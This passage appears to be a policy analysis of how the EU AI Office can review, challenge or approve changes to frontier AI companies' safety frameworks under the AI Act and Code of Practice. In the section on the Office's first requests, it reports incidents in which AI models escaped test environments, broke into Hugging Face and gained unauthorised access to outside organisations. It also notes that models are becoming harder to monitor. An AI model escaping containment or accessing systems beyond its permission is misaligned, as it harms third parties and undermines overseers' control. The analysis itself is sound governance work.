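An outside supervisor would want to examine July's change to the automated research threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold, which is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall rate the same. This reasoning is defensible but open to debate. However, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold, and the obligation to have a heavily redacted Risk Report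 reviewed externally depends on that label. A narrower threshold can therefore also delay the mandatory review, although the Trust can now request one at any time.

It is less clear how the Code applies to Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause. The Code bars a signatory from proceeding with a model whose systemic risks it has found unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic could drop the promise from its voluntary policy, but removing the rule from its Framework would have breached the Code. Within the Framework, it could only change its criteria for accepting a risk, and it would have had to justify that change and notify the AI Office.

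Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect, with a list of differences, and keeps a public log of its reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The AI Office could therefore read version 3.0 on 24 February. Under the Code, Anthropic would have had until 3 March to send the Office a Framework update confirmed on 24 February.

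### Other companies

Much less is known about how the remaining signatories have adapted. Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. xAI's Risk Management Framework is dated 20 August, three weeks after the Commission announced the first signatories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes both in its comparison of company policies with the Code. The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced these policies but doesn't prove that it did.

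Microsoft and Amazon both published frameworks in February 2025, before the Code was final. Mistral AI was not among the twelve companies whose published frameworks researchers evaluated at the end of that year. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must still submit a Framework to the AI Office. For all five companies, the public documents don't show whether the filed Framework matches the published one or is stricter or looser.

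Meta updated its Frontier AI Framework to version 1.1 on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out and four days before Meta refused to sign it. The framework focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and left out two of the Code's four risks. Because Meta was not a signatory, it did not have to give the AI Office a changelog for that revision.

### Studies that compare the frameworks

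In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues looked for existing company practices that correspond to the Code's safety measures. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies and, for most measures, found relevant passages from at least five. They gave no scores and did not judge whether any company complied. Their findings mainly count against the complaint that the Code invented new burdens. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a passage in a policy doesn't show that the company follows it.

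In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the policies of eight companies with the Code's measures. Separate tables cover how the companies govern risks, identify them (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025)) and treat them (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025)). The comparison lists frameworks for five of the companies and none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

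*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. In the first version, since revised, the companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had not set quantitative limits on the risk they would tolerate or specified when they would pause development. The criteria were stricter than the Code, so a low score is not evidence that a company breached it.

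These comparisons soon became outdated. The Institute used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced three months later. For OpenAI it used the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since named the governance framework as its summary under the Code. Anyone making a new comparison would have to choose which of a company's two documents to grade, and the Framework that matters legally would still be unavailable.

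### Two readings of the practice

There is a good case for keeping the documents separate. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has reason to promise little, but in a voluntary policy it can try ideas that may fail. Anthropic calls its outside reviews an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for them. It might well have tried fewer such experiments if it had been required to write them all into its Framework. OpenAI also decided to slow down Astra because of a voluntary rule that is not in its public compliance document.

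The less favourable reading is that companies can keep their stricter promises in documents they can change without telling a regulator. When Anthropic welcomed the California law, it wrote that the law ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But the law covers only the commitments a company puts in its compliance framework. Two months later, Anthropic gave up its best-known commitment, which was outside that framework. It explained the change openly, but nobody outside the company was entitled to a better justification. On the evidence so far, this reading is the more convincing one for promises about when to stop, which are the hardest to keep.

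However, the separation may be less complete than it looks. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. If a company relies on its voluntary policy to conclude that a risk is acceptable, its Framework ought to describe that part of the policy, so changing that part also changes the Framework. If OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework raises the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the company will have to either change the matching tier in its Framework and notify the AI Office, or keep two different thresholds for the same danger.

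## What the AI Office can do about a change, and whether that is outside approval

The AI Office cannot veto an update to a Framework, and the AI Act does not let it annul one afterwards. It can ask about the update, test the model, request safeguards and, in the extreme case, ask the provider to withdraw the model from the market. These powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, formally belong to the Commission, but the AI Office exercises them. According to the Commission, the Act applies from 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

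### From a request for information to a fine

The Office usually begins with "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with providers since 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice". The Office keeps its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents a provider has drawn up to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline.

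Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It may do this if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators' access may include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

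Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to comply with certain obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or ignores a requested measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all of these. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

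In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### What the Office could do about a relaxed cyber tier

The fictional provider described earlier raised the threshold for its cyber tier from eight-hour to forty-hour challenges. Its model can solve fifteen-hour challenges, so it no longer needs the stricter safeguards. Once the Office has the new text, it could ask for the reasoning behind the forty hours, the test results and the provider's assessment of whether its Framework is still adequate. A poor justification would breach the Code, but the Code is not law. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show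 that the provider infringed the Act, most likely the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The wording of Article 93 makes it awkward to demand a correction. The power to request compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation of a cyber risk, but only if it has already evaluated the model under Article 92 and the results raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. The Office would therefore have to test the model first. It would also have to argue that a model at fifteen hours is dangerous without identity checks, which is harder than arguing that the provider has justified its new tier badly.

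The Commission's most drastic request, that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, has the fewest written conditions. Article 93 requires any request to be necessary and appropriate, but it does not require an evaluation before this one. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex, refers more broadly to enforcing "the obligations" through requests for measures. The Commission could cite it to argue that it may demand compliance with Article 55 directly, but a provider would probably contest this. A fine would not depend on that reading, because Article 101 covers infringements of the Act generally.

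None of this would undo the change to the Framework. The Commission could request that the provider restore identity checks for customers who want advanced cyber capabilities, and the provider would then have to run this model much as the old tier required. But the threshold in the Framework would still be forty hours, and the Office would have to repeat the process for the next model.

A binding commitment could go further. If a provider offers, during a structured dialogue with the Office, to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct. If a provider made a binding promise to apply the eight-hour tier to all its models for two years, it could no longer raise the tier on its own, and if it broke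 the promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed. Although the company has to offer the commitment, this is the closest the Act comes to a safety rule that a company cannot rewrite alone.

Interim measures could matter if the provider relaxed its tier just before launching a stronger model. If the Office saw the change in time and had the evidence, the Commission could use them to block the launch. That would amount to a veto over the release, though not over the Framework.

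### The first requests and the planned investigations

The Commission first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when, according to Mätzler, the Office sent providers a letter titled "Simple request for information". Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some of the questions concerned copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

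Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the safety questions to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. She said the requests to providers of the most advanced models covered three topics, the first being security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

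Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were the background to her question about secure environments. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises, both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

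In November the Commission asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a Commission spokesperson's statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

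The Office has taken no publicly known action over an update to a Framework. The closest is the November question about risk assessment, which a company might answer by describing a revised Framework. But that question is about how companies responded to an accident, and presumably whether they tightened their rules enough. The Office may have objected to a relaxed tier in one of its dialogues, which are not public.

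### The dispute over research

Sources disagree on whether the Act covers the escapes. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the Commission had no authority over the tests. The New York Times, as summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), described the Hugging Face breach as a murky area for enforcement. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

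If the model was unreleased, the lawyers have the plainer reading of the definition. Their argument is weaker if the company was testing a model it already sold, because the exclusion ends when the model goes on the market. It also seems odd for a law on systemic risk not to cover a model that has already attacked outside computers merely because nobody could buy it yet. But the Commission would have to reconcile the law's purpose with its text, and the Court of Justice might not agree with its reading.

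Under the Code, a company may proceed with developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, so a Framework can contain rules for models that nobody outside the company has used. Promises to pause or slow development mostly apply before a model is on sale. If the exemption is broad, a company could relax such rules and the Commission would have little basis in the Act for a fine until the model was on sale.

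### Approval, review and verification

Outside sign-off on a safety framework can mean several things. One is prior approval, where a change takes effect only after the outside body has agreed to it. Neither the Act nor the Code requires this.

The EU can review a change and intervene after it takes effect. This is considerably more than a filing requirement, since the Commission can demand the company's reasons, gain access to its systems and remove its product from the market. But the company's new rule applies in the meantime, and the Office needs time and grounds to act. If the Office does nothing, the change stands, but this does not mean that the Office agrees with it.

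Independent verification is a different matter, because it concerns whether a company's claims are true. The Code provides some of it in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model with regard to that risk.
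- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security. The company chooses them, which is a weakness, but it must explain its choice in the Model Report and give them enough access and time. The Commission is stricter about the experts it appoints under Article 92. For example, it considers whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

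External evaluators test models and have no role in Framework changes. In the example, they could confirm that the model solves challenges that take an expert fifteen hours, but the provider would not have to ask them whether its cyber tier should start at eight hours or at forty.

### Whether the Office can check what it receives

The chairs who drafted the safety chapter have defended it as the best framework of its kind. That claim is reasonable compared with the voluntary policies that preceded it, since no company previously had to give a regulator its unredacted rules or have outsiders test its models. But the Office may still be unable to tell whether what it receives is accurate.

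Three European non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised in November. They wrote that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computation and test results, and the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed. Article 92 already gives the Commission the legal means to verify nearly anything about a model, but it needs people who can use them.

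The AI Office has few safety staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, and The New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 in late September. That is fewer than six for each of the perhaps seven companies that the safety chapter governs, and the unit also supervises other providers. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

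The Scientific Panel supports the Office, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would be the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The same announcement introduced a tool that lets company staff report violations confidentially. An employee who knows the real reason a company moved a tier might be more useful to the Office than another evaluation.

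More staff would not fully answer Martino Lena's objection about definitions that providers set. She gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice. A company that counted refusals as failures could bring a model below a capability threshold without changing its Framework, and the Office would receive no changelog. Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which companies make such judgements, so that it can compare and challenge them. That would help the Office find disguised changes, but it would still have to decide which choices to accept.

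Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such a team could learn of a planned change while the company was still drafting it, which the present rules do not guarantee. The implementing regulation already allows employee-level access, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose, not permanently. Companies may also accept embedded evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in the autumn of 2026, a few days after news that it had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. This sequence suggests that voluntary access is hard to rely on.

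Companies have worried more about too much oversight than too little. Google's Kent Walker warned in 2025 that steps that slow approvals could hold back AI development in Europe, and Meta complained of overreach. The current procedure for Frameworks gives them little reason to complain about delays, but that objection would be much stronger if changes needed prior approval.

### The case for and against prior approval

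The best argument for prior approval is that some consequences of a weaker rule are hard to reverse. If a company drops a safeguard and criminals use the model to find vulnerabilities, restoring the safeguard a few months later does not undo the attacks. If the company has released the model's weights, a recall may achieve almost nothing. Approval would also shift the burden of proof. Today the Office needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can request mitigation, whereas a company seeking approval would have to show that its new tier was safe. The company is better placed to make the case because it has the test results and the specialists. Companies are also most tempted to move a threshold when a valuable model is about to cross it, which is when their own judgement is least reliable.

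However, requiring approval could delay improvements as well as weakenings. OpenAI added new monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, and it should not have had to wait for a regulator to do so. The wait could be long, because Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times in 134 days, and if seven companies revised their Frameworks at that rate, the Office would receive about 75 applications a year. That estimate is probably high, but with 40 people the Office might still approve most applications after a cursory look. A company could then cite the approval in its defence if something went wrong. Companies would also have another reason to keep their Frameworks vague and put their stricter promises in voluntary policies, which would not need approval.

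Most of these objections are less serious if only changes that weaken a Framework need approval. American nuclear regulation makes this distinction for emergency plans. An operator may change its plan without approval if it can show that the change does not make the plan less effective, but it must report the change within 30 days. A change that makes the plan less effective needs prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar rule for Frameworks would let a company add monitoring immediately but require approval before it raised a cyber tier from eight hours to forty.

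Some changes would be hard to classify, such as replacing one test with another, and companies would still have an incentive to write vague Frameworks. The Office would also need the expertise to refuse an application and defend its refusal in court. The case for requiring approval before a company weakens its main risk tiers still seems stronger than the case against, provided that the Office has a short deadline and enough staff to meet it. For all other changes, review afterwards is probably enough.

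A binding approval rule would almost certainly require an amendment to the Act. A revised Code could more easily add a waiting period, with signatories sending the Office any change that weakens a tier, say, 20 business days before applying it. The Office still couldn't refuse the change, but it would have four weeks to question the company, and the Commission could prepare interim measures before the weaker rule took effect.
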